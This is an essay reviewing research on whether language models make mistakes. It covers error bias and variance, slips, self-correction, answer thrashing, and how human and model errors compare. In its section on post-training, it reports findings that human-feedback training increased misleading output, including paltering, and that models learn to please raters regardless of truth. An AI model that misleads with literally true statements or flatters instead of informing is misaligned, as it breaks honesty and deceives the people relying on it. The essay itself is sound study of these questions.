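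The text-prediction objective scores the probabilities a model assigns, so a sentence the model produces isn't enough to show whether it made a prediction error. Imagine that in the training source, the words "The capital of Australia is" are followed by "Canberra" 90% of the time, "Sydney" 8% of the time and something else 2% of the time. A base model that gives exactly these probabilities has predicted perfectly, and at a temperature of 1 it will produce "Sydney" 8% of the time. If it cut "Sydney" to 0.1% and gave the difference to "Canberra", it would name the right capital more often but predict the text less well, and its average penalty at that position would rise from about 0.38 to 0.65. A model that gave "Sydney" 30% would be making a prediction error even when it produced "Canberra".

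Suppose a developer's specification requires an assistant to answer factual questions correctly and to admit when it is unsure. "Sydney" is a mistake if a user asks for the capital of Australia because they are applying for a visa, but it is a good answer if the user is writing a quiz and wants a tempting wrong option. A true answer can also be a mistake under this specification. If the model guesses "Canberra" and presents it as certain, it has failed to admit that it was unsure.

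The sentence is false no matter what produced it. It isn't always a mistake, since the quiz writer wanted a false sentence. But when someone asks for a fact and gets this sentence, the answer is wrong.

The defence that the model did what engineers built it to do works only if we judge the model by how well it predicts text. Even then, the model's probabilities must have been accurate, which nobody can check from one answer.

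### "ChatGPT is bullshit"

The best-known argument for judging chatbots by what their designers trained them to do is in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They used a definition from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar tries to hide the truth while a bullshitter doesn't care what it is. Their example is a student who hasn't done the reading and writes an essay to sound knowledgeable, which may include true statements, but only because they sound convincing.

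Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers made it to produce text that looks like a person wrote it. They conclude that its output is at least "soft bullshit", which is bullshit produced without any intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They argue more tentatively that ChatGPT may also produce "hard bullshit", which involves that intention, because it imitates someone who has beliefs to share.

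"ChatGPT is bullshit" (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) objects to the word "hallucination" partly because it suggests that something unusual happens when the output is false. The paper argues that the same process produces true and false sentences, so a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right. It also warns against saying that chatbots make mistakes while pursuing the truth, because they aren't pursuing it.

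This is a claim about the model's aims. Hicks, Humphries and Slater call the output inaccurate, so they accept that it contains what Turing called errors of conclusion. Similarly, a teacher who finds a false date in the bluffing student's essay will mark it wrong, whether or not the student cared about getting it right.

In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024), the philosopher Sarah Fisher argues that the comparison between models and bullshitters is broadly right but faces a difficulty. A speaker normally needs intentions to say anything. Wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees isn't telling anyone to be quiet. If a model has no intentions, it isn't saying anything either, and so can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

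Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention attitudes. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a request for facts without having assessed the answer for truth. Plain next-word prediction meets this definition. A model that looks up the answer, or passes a calculation to other software and reports the result, does not. To avoid bullshitting, the model doesn't need a true answer or even a good source. On Fisher's account, a model that repeats a false claim from an outdated website is wrong but not bullshitting, like a person who believed a bad book.

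Fisher's own test shows how hard it is to tell from outside which of these a model is doing. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 and a soaked, smiling Major. In November ChatGPT answered the same question by saying there was no record of the incident. Fisher at first thought that ChatGPT might have started checking its answers, but she adds that other users could still get false accounts with similar questions. Sampling alone can produce different answers on different days, so two conversations can't show whether ChatGPT had started checking.

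Other replies question the claim about what chatbots are for. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that the bullshit critique has implausible implications, and distinguishes several philosophical models of function. In one, which Larry Wright proposed in 1973, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts make a noise and pump blood, but animals have them because they pump blood. A chatbot's function, by that test, need not be what its designers first intended. Companies keep running chatbots partly because people find the answers useful, and for many questions an answer is useful only if it is correct.

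### What post-training changes

Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument fits a base model best. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about base models by considering what a belief is. If someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant imagines that they are, the falsehood is no fault in the imagining, but it would be a fault in a belief. Truth is the standard for a belief, and a state with a different standard isn't a belief. The job of a base model's internal states is to help predict text. Even if the model contained a detailed picture of the world, a simpler but false picture would not be a defect if it predicted the text better.

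Hofweber and colleagues argue that post-training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they contribute to truthfulness. Truth then becomes one of the standards for those states, and they can count as beliefs.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) is more doubtful. It points out that a model could learn to predict an invented language whose words refer to nothing, so prediction alone doesn't give the model a job that involves the world. It then argues that later training is unlikely to supply one, because today's models owe their impressive abilities to pretraining. But a system can get its job from a different source than its abilities. A guide dog could see and walk before it met its trainer, but it still makes a mistake if it leads its owner into traffic, because the trainer selected it and rewarded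 it for keeping people safe.

One could also say that the real model is the text predictor and that post-training only masks it. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) came close to this view when it said that such training does little to change what models "really" do. But the same passage says that what the finished product is like matters more than how it was made. If so, the fact that an assistant was first trained to predict text can't show that it has nothing to do with truth. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea of a mask outright, because post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

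Whether post-training rewards truth matters more. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so the model learns to satisfy people regardless of whether its statements are true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback increased every type of bullshit it measured, including paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. A model could therefore produce fewer false sentences while misleading people more.

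*The Polite Liar* goes too far in leaving truth out altogether. Raters notice some falsehoods, and automatic checks reward a sum only if it is correct. GPT-5-mini's results in Kalai and colleagues' test are also hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. Its ordinary answers were right 43% of the time, but the extra answers it gave when told to guess were right only about 9% of the time (assuming that its other answers didn't change). So it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. A student who cared only about sounding knowledgeable would have no reason to leave those questions blank.

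### Working normally and still getting it wrong

People's senses can mislead them without being faulty. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water. Someone who concludes that it is bent is mistaken, even though their eyes are working properly.

Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske have tried to explain how a state inside an animal can be wrong. Roughly, they say that natural selection gives the state a function, such as indicating food or danger, and that the state misrepresents the world when it occurs without the food or danger. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends this idea to language models, since training keeps weights that reduce prediction error much as natural selection keeps useful traits.

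On this account, an animal's signals can be wrong most of the time. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn of danger, and other beavers take cover. The slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because taking cover helps only when the danger is real. False alarms might be so common because ignoring a real predator is much worse than taking cover unnecessarily. In a hypothetical case where a beaver loses 1 unit of feeding time by taking cover and suffers harm equal to 100 units by ignoring a real predator, it should take cover whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. Beavers that take cover at 2% are behaving as well as they can, even though 98 of every 100 alarms are false.

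If working normally ruled out mistakes, the beaver's false alarms and seeing a straight stick in water as bent would not be mistakes. The pupils who learned to borrow from the leftmost column would not be mistaken either, since they generalised in an ordinary way from the examples in their lessons. The argument that models can't be mistaken when they work normally therefore proves too much, because it also implies that many of people's best-known mistakes are not mistakes.

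A system that works as designed can still be mistaken, because a mistake is not a kind of malfunction. A malfunction is a departure from the way a system should operate, while a mistake is an output that falls short of a standard, and either can occur without the other. Pentium chips with no faulty parts gave wrong answers, and a stopped clock is broken but shows the right time twice a day.

Defenders of the argument can still reply that an eye's job is to show how things are, so a misleading view of the stick is a failure at that job even though no part of the eye is faulty. A language model's job, they would say, is to predict text, and a false sentence is not a failure at that.

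But this reply depends on how broadly one describes the job, and Dretske found the same difficulty in bacteria. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this leads them down, away from the oxygen in surface water, which would kill them. A nearby bar magnet can lead them up into that water. The magnets have then made a mistake if their job is to indicate where the safe water is, but not if it is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field around them. Dretske doubted that anything in so simple an organism settles which description is right. One could likewise deny that the eye is mistaken by saying that its job is only to register the light that reaches it.

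For a base model, the narrow description is reasonable, because engineers trained it only to predict text. If it produces the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and someone relies on that as an answer, the mistake is arguably that person's. The narrow description is much harder to defend for an assistant whose developer rewarded it for correct answers and offers it to the public as a source of them.

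## Do models make slips, and can they catch them?

A chatbot that gives a wrong answer and then a right one on the next attempt seems to have made a slip, like a person who forgets a carry and gets the sum right on adding the column again. The tests used for the forgotten carry can help decide whether it was a slip: does the mistake recur, was the right answer available, and can the system detect the mistake?

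### Asking the same question thirty times

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested on a large scale whether models repeat their errors. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or in its fellowship programme. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes.

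For a multiple-choice question, the right answer can be written as a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others. Each of the model's answers can be written in the same way. In one version of the method, the error is the squared distance between the two lists, and

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

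where $y$ is the right answer, $f$ is one of the model's answers, $\bar f$ is the average of its answers and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over attempts. Hägele and colleagues then add up the variance over all the questions and divide it by the total error. They call the result error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time.

Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right. Model A always gives the same answer to a given question, so it always misses the same 40%. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2 (1 for the option it should have chosen and 1 for the option it did choose), so the average across all questions is 0.8. None of this error is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.

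Model B's answers vary. On every question, it chooses the right option 60% of the time and the three wrong options 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. Its squared bias is $0.4^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.22$ and its variance is 0.58. The total is again 0.8, but the error-incoherence is 0.58/0.8, or 0.725.

Both models would get the same mark on an ordinary exam, but averaging several answers to each question improves only model B. With ten answers to each question, its variance falls to 0.058 and its total error to about 0.28, while model A's error stays at 0.8. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with OpenAI's o4-mini, using 320 answers to each question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers they averaged.

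Error-incoherence does not measure the share of mistakes that are slips, though. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a squared bias of 0.75 and a variance of 0.75, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. Half of its error counts as variance, but its mistakes aren't slips because, like the student who guesses on a multiple-choice test, it doesn't know the answer.

### Longer reasoning and more varied mistakes

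In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of that year. The results may not hold for the models of late 2026. The tests included questions on graduate-level science, general knowledge and safety, as well as repairs to real software. For most of the multiple-choice results, the researchers asked the leading models for a probability for each option, so the models could express doubt, and measured the error with logarithms instead of squares. The other versions of the method gave similar patterns.

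The clearest result comes from Hägele and colleagues, who found that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that changes from one attempt to the next, was higher on questions the model reasoned about for longer. It was also higher on software repairs that took more steps.

Those were also the harder questions, which could explain the result. The researchers therefore compared the longer half of the attempts at one question with the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence.

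This comparison holds the question constant but doesn't settle why longer attempts vary more. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the reason may lie in the questions. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can be found for almost any of them. If so, people's answers should also spread across more options when they think for longer. Hägele and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know whether this happens.

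Giving a model a larger reasoning budget is different from selecting the attempts in which it happened to reason for longer. A larger budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the extra reasoning may give a model more chances to go back and correct itself.

The results by size are less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones made fewer mistakes overall, and their mistakes on easy questions were less varied. On the hardest questions, variance made up a constant or growing share of the error as the models got larger, although the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance.

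In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objected that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of general knowledge questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. In replies to the post, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They defended the finding that larger models are not consistently more coherent, and described the link between error-incoherence and task length as "extremely robust".

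RobertM also objects that a share of the error doesn't measure the error's size. If a better version of model B had a total error of only 0.10, of which 0.08 was variance, its error-incoherence would rise from 0.725 to 0.8 even though its answers would vary far less than before. A reader who saw a headline about models becoming "more incoherent" could easily expect the answers to vary more.

The experiments show that many of these models' mistakes don't recur on the next attempt, especially on long tasks. This rules out the idea that a model always fails in the same way under the same conditions, but it doesn't show that the mistakes are accidental.

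### Variation that somebody chose

Much of the variation in a model's answers comes from sampling, which engineers add on purpose. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 55% chance of giving the wrong answer to a two-option question and a 45% chance of giving the right one. Its answers will look inconsistent, with an error-incoherence of 0.45. At a temperature near zero, the same model gives the wrong answer every time, and the error-incoherence is 0. Lowering the temperature doesn't change what the model learned, but it makes a mistake that looked partly accidental look entirely built in.

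The experiments had other sources of variation besides the temperature setting. On the general knowledge and science questions, Hägele and colleagues usually used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each. A model that was sensitive to the choice of examples would therefore show variance even if it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. In the experiment with the mathematical function, the temperature was zero, and the variance came from different starting points.

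Chacón Sartori (2025) argues in *Architectures of Error* that programmers' work varies for structured reasons, such as experience, fatigue and preference for a particular programming language, whereas a model's output varies because the model is random by design. He still regards human errors as structural rather than accidental. Models' errors are also structural in his view, but they come from statistics instead of cognition.

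The contrast is too sharp. The random draw decides which answer a model gives on a particular attempt, but the weights and the prompt decide which answers are likely. The results by length and difficulty show that the amount of variation also has a pattern. Sampling resembles the noise in Dell's model of speech, which affects when a speaker says "rat" for "cat" but doesn't make "rat" a more likely slip than "dog". The main difference is that an operator can turn down a model's noise but not a speaker's.

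### How a test can hide what a model can do

A slip requires both variation and the ability to give the right answer. According to Millière and Rathkopf in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, researchers often accept that a person who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, but they rarely consider that a model might also fail despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf call this "auxiliary oversight" and describe three kinds of factor that can hide a model's competence.

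One kind is an extra demand in the task. To test whether a model can distinguish "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied", a researcher could show it both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is better, or measure the probability that the model gives to each. Hu and Frank found that the two methods give different results and that models often do better on the probability measure. To answer the direct question, a model must make an explicit judgement about the grammar and report the right number, as well as tracking the grammar itself.

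Such demands can also distort comparisons with people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people matched subjects and verbs better than models did in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

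Whether a model makes a mistake also depends on how much computation it can do before it answers. A model that has to answer at once may fail at a problem that it solves when it can write out the steps. The students who had five seconds to multiply eight numbers faced the same limit.

A model can correct a slip without writing out its reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat part of its internal computation as many times as the researchers choose before it produces a word. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. After more repetitions, with the same weights, it favoured "glow sticks", which is right.

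The harness, the software surrounding a model, matters in a similar way. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of low-level code and reported the results in its system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The model's fastest version ran 190 times as fast as the original with the standard harness and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting the model's performance.

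The remaining factor is interference from another process inside the model. Researchers have studied this in small models trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Early in training, such a model memorises the answers to its training examples. It then develops a method that works for any pair of numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that for a while the model contains both, and the memorised answers interfere with the method, so it still does badly on new sums. Its performance improves later, as the memorised answers fade.

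Someone determined to defend a model could blame any failure on an auxiliary factor, and a dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard it is to rule this out. In one such puzzle, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that models could match or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which suggested that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool.

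Millière and Rathkopf say that a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. This rule is reasonable, but applying it requires some knowledge of the system's parts. Without that knowledge, the best evidence comes from removing the suspected obstacle without giving away the answer. If a model solves the scrambled puzzles when it has a counting tool, it was right to blame its earlier failures on counting, but if it still fails, that explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

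### Right answers behind wrong ones

There is also more direct evidence that models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Adi Simhi and colleagues found questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the setting, for example by adding other questions with wrong answers to the prompt. The models then got some of the original questions wrong. These mistakes were not due to ignorance, and they are one of the closest parallels to a person making a mistake despite knowing better. However, a prompt full of wrong answers might also lead a model to continue the pattern, which is not much like a person forgetting to carry a digit in addition.

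In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a model's answer was right. The probe's input was the model's internal state, the long lists of numbers it computes at each step as it processes text. The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. For some questions, the model answered wrongly nearly every time, but the probe could still pick out one of the rare right answers.

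In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found still larger gaps. A model's internal state separated right answers from wrong ones better than its output probabilities did, by an average of 40%. In some cases, the internal state ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

A mistake can pass one test for a slip and fail another. If a model made the same mistake a thousand times, it would look like a bug, because slips aren't expected to recur so consistently. But if the right answer was available to the model, the mistake also goes against its competence, as a slip does. People make mistakes like this too, as when they call the white of an egg the "yolk" despite knowing the difference.

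How much such results count depends on whether "available" means that information is present in the model or that the model can use it. A probe shows only that some information is present. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong, and Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of task often worked poorly on another. Simhi and colleagues relied on right answers that the model had produced itself, which is stronger evidence of competence.

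Information available at the beginning of a task can also lose its influence later. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another post on LessWrong, describes this in long programming tasks. The model receives a description of what the program should do, works through many smaller requirements, and then writes something that doesn't solve the original problem. This is like a lapse, or the error of Norman's driver, whose intention to turn off for the fish store wasn't active enough when the turn came.

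The post predicts that such failures account for most of the error-incoherence in *The Hot Mess of AI*. It proposes testing this by repeating the forgotten information just before the decision and seeing whether the model gets it right. So far this is only a prediction, and it fits long software tasks better than multiple-choice questions, where there is much less to lose track of.

### Early evidence on whether models detect their mistakes

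Chacón Sartori's strongest claim about how people and models differ is that a model "cannot autonomously recognize its failures". Programmers can notice a mistake, think about it and improve, often with the help of colleagues. He also says that current models can't assess the limits of their knowledge or signal that they don't know something.

Evidence against the general claim already existed in 2023. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Muru Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that were hard to answer without working through several steps. The models tended to answer immediately and then justify the answer. In one example, ChatGPT answered that 9,677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745. In fact, 13 × 745 is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime. When the researchers asked separately whether 9,677 was divisible by 13, ChatGPT correctly answered no. Across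 the experiment, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes this way, and GPT-4 87%.

The false claim about 13 was therefore not due to ignorance. The model had already written "no", which made an invented factor a likely continuation. A person who gives a hasty answer and then defends it does something similar. The experiment shows that these models could recognise their mistakes when researchers picked out the false claim and presented it in a new conversation. It doesn't show whether they would have done so unprompted.

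Asking a model to check its own work gave much worse results. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 solve school mathematics problems, then review and revise its answers. It got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Like "are you sure?", a request to look for problems can suggest that there is one.

### Later work on self-correction and confidence

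*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models that can recognise a mistake also correct it when it is their own. Tsui gave 14 models the same errors, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The models often corrected the user's error but continued from their own as if it were right. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%, which roughly means that in their own answers they failed to correct nearly two-thirds of the errors they could correct in someone else's text.

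Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A single word can't teach a model arithmetic, so the models must already have had the ability. But the word also hints that something may be wrong. Tsui inserted the errors himself, and the models may respond differently to errors they produce.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training examples, which mostly show finished answers without mistakes. People who write example answers for an AI company leave out their false starts, so the examples rarely show anyone stopping to correct an error. Reasoning models had much less of a blind spot. Their training rewards a correct final answer, and going back over a mistake can help to produce one.

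Other experiments test whether models can anticipate their mistakes. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Christopher Ackerman (2025) used games instead of asking models how confident they were, because a model could learn to talk about confidence without having any useful information about it. In one game, a model could either answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, so it did well only if it kept the questions it was likely to get right. Leading models released since early 2024 showed some ability to do this, but it was limited and depended on the setting.

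This agrees with the results for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the factual questions in Kalai and colleagues' test and would have got most of those wrong. Chacón Sartori's statement that models can't signal "I don't know" was no longer accurate for such models, but they do it imperfectly. All four leading models in the later test guessed too often, even when the questions stated a penalty for wrong answers.

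More recently, Anthropic reported that its own model Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that it did not release to the public, corrected itself better than earlier Claude models. In one case, the model gave part of a task to a subagent, a second copy working under its direction, and got incorrect information back. It worked out why the subagent had made the mistake and fixed the cause instead of simply trying again. Experienced testers said earlier versions would often acknowledge this kind of mistake and then immediately repeat it.

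These are impressions from Anthropic's staff and testers, which the company says should be read only as illustrations, and not all of them are favourable. Anthropic's engineers found that when the model investigated faults in live systems, it often confused correlation with causation and couldn't change course to consider other explanations. It also tended to settle on a single cause when there were several. The model's remaining mistakes could be subtler and take people longer to find.

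Chacón Sartori anticipates some of this progress. He discusses programs in which several copies of a model check one another's code, and cites Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, who found promising results but also a tendency to persist with early mistakes. He argues, however, that such systems still depend on people to define what counts as a mistake. If someone told a model to treat every error in its code as a success, it would not object, however much it checked its own work.

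That may be true, but a system can detect that its output falls short of a standard without having chosen the standard. Programmers usually get their standards from others too, learning from teachers what good code looks like and from clients what the program should do. Chacón Sartori adds that a person who changes their idea of success has to live with the consequences for their own well-being, and asks what could affect a model in that way. This is a real difference in what is at stake, but it doesn't show that models can't recognise their failures.

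### How people catch their own errors

People check their own actions quickly but unreliably. When someone presses the wrong key in a quick laboratory task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic signal within about a tenth of a second, before anyone points out the mistake.

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) showed that this rapid checking can be separate from what a person believes about their performance. They asked skilled typists to type words while a program secretly altered the text on the screen, adding errors the typists hadn't made and correcting some they had. The typists tended to take the blame for the added errors and the credit for the corrections. But their typing slowed down only after their real errors, including those the program had corrected.

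The gap between a probe's results and a model's answer resembles the typists' case in that something inside the system separates right from wrong more accurately than the system's own report does. But the typists' signal changed what they did next, while a probe may detect something that has no effect on the model's output.

There may be a closer parallel in speech. In Dell's network, a slip is more likely when two words are almost equally active. Nazbanou Nozari, Dell and Myrna Schwartz proposed in 2011 that speakers can use this conflict to detect errors without listening to themselves. A language model's probabilities contain the same kind of information. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49%, the choice is much less certain than if they have 99% and 1%. Ordinary sampling draws a token in either case, but a developer can add a check that uses the probabilities.

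Such a warning works only if the system is uncertain which answer is right. It would not help a pupil who confidently takes the smaller digit from the larger, or a model that gives a false answer a probability of 99%. Simhi and colleagues later found that models sometimes give wrong answers with high certainty even to questions they can answer correctly, so this kind of check would miss some slips as well.

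### Answer thrashing

The closest thing to a human slip in this research is a rare fault in Claude models, which Anthropic named "answer thrashing" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. While reasoning about a problem, the model reaches one answer but writes another, flags the error, and then writes the wrong answer again.

*Answer Thrashing*, an online digest of Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two examples. In one, the model had worked out that the answer was either 405 or 810 milliwatts, but repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW", which is 810 with a misplaced decimal point, and complained that it kept writing the wrong number. In the other, it was trying to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" in a computer program but repeatedly wrote "UseFieldNameByDefault". The problem affected about 0.01% of transcripts and was about 70% less common in Mythos Preview than in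 Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, but sometimes it left the answer blank.

This behaviour meets two of the tests for a slip. The model had the right name available, since it wrote that it was trying to produce that name, and it detected the error without help. But the model repeated the error, whereas a person who says "reputation" for "representation" normally gets it right on the second attempt. Some human slips do repeat, though. People who have just changed a familiar password may type the old one several times in a row, knowing each time that it is wrong.

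The comparison with an old password may extend to the cause. *Claude Opus 4.6 is driven*, a review of the model, quotes Claude as saying that a memorised wrong answer had overridden the one it computed. A model's comment when asked about its own system card is poor evidence of what happened inside the model. Still, the explanation is plausible, because the small models trained on modular addition showed the same kind of interference between memorised answers and a general method.

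If that explanation is right, training caused the error by strengthening the wrong answer, even though the model was able to give the right one. The error would then be both a slip and built in. The same is true of the mistake made by Norman's driver, who goes home without the fish because years of driving have made that route automatic.

The model's protests are harder to interpret. In the Opus 4.6 case, it wrote that a demon had possessed it. Models learn from a lot of text by frustrated people, so these words don't show that anything in the model resembles frustration. The model also wrote, correctly, that its answer was wrong. That statement is easier to check, and it is the part that matters for self-detection.

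## Do people and models go wrong on the same problems?

To find out whether people and models make the same mistakes, researchers compare their error profiles, meaning which problems they get wrong and which wrong answers they give. Asking a model the same question many times only shows whether the model repeats its mistake.

### Calculus and cabbages

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, expect people's mistakes and language models' mistakes to follow different patterns. They think people tend to make mistakes in clusters, at the edges of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, will do worse when tired, and may well admit to not knowing much calculus. A language model's mistakes, they say, are spread more evenly across subjects. A model may be as likely to get calculus wrong as to say that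 cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident in both cases.

If models make mistakes that people don't, many ordinary safeguards will miss them, because those safeguards are designed around mistakes people are known to make. Hospital staff, for example, count surgical instruments because they know that surgical teams sometimes leave one inside a patient. Someone who uses a model for a business problem would also have to check for errors about things as basic as what money is.

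The essay gives examples but no measurements, and it acknowledges that people share some of the oddities. Rewording a question, for instance, can change a model's answer, but it also changes people's answers in opinion polls.

Schneier and Sanders make two separate claims, that models fail on different problems from people and that models' failures follow no obvious pattern. A model with strange but regular weaknesses would surprise people at first, but anyone who studied it long enough could learn where it fails.

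### Syllogisms

Psychologists have tested people on syllogisms for about a century, so syllogisms were a natural first test for comparing people with models. A syllogism has two premises, and the task is to say what follows from them. For example, if all bakers are artists and some bakers are chemists, then some artists are chemists. Of the 64 forms, 27 have a valid conclusion, and the correct answer for the rest is "nothing follows". In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of 139 people with those of two families of base models, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

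On the 27 forms with a conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time. Unlike in the cabbage example, every form that was hard for PaLM 2 was also hard for people.

The wrong answers also overlapped. Given "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. That doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. People gave the right answer, that some chemists (the bakers) are not artists, only 3% of the time. This error was one of the three strongest human fallacies in the data, and all three also stood out in PaLM 2's answers.

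Llama 2 was about as accurate as people overall, but it struggled with some forms that people find easy, such as "some A are B, all B are C". PaLM 2 almost never answered "nothing follows", which is the correct answer for 37 of the forms. People are also reluctant to give that answer, but much less so.

Developers have since replaced all of these models. Still, two model families from the same year failed on different problems, which is a reason to be careful with general claims about how models fail.

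### Turning wrong answers into programs

A syllogism test offers only nine answers, so people and models can easily pick the same one for different reasons. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, has far more possible wrong answers. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and fill in the result cell by cell. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red.

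In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for rules that would produce the wrong answers. In the puzzle with the shapes, colouring the rightmost shape red gives the most common wrong answer. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

They automated the search in three steps:

1. They began with a program that solves the puzzle correctly, in a small programming language with 160 operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape.
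2. They gave a language model (a version of Google's Gemini) the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong answer. They asked it to edit a few lines, never more than eight, so that the program would produce the wrong answer. The model made 15 attempts for each answer.
3. They ran every edited program and kept those whose output matched the wrong answer. For all but the smallest grids, they allowed up to two cells to differ.

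The language model only proposes programs, and running them shows whether they work.

The human answers came from an existing collection of attempts at ARC puzzles by more than 1,700 people. LeGris and colleagues left out blank grids, copies of grids in the puzzle, and answers with only one or two wrong cells, which were probably misclicks. That left 7,402 wrong attempts. They also gave 400 of the puzzles to two open-weight models, ten times each, and ran one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, at three levels of reasoning effort.

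| | Right answers | Wrong answers that a program reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% |

The 49.1% for people includes puzzles that the models didn't attempt. On the 400 puzzles that both attempted, the figure for people was 52.5%, almost the same as for Qwen3.5-27B.

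These matches are hard to explain if the errors are random. Ten colours can fill even a ten-cell grid in ten billion ways, so a random answer would rarely match the output of a program that differs from the correct one by only a few lines.

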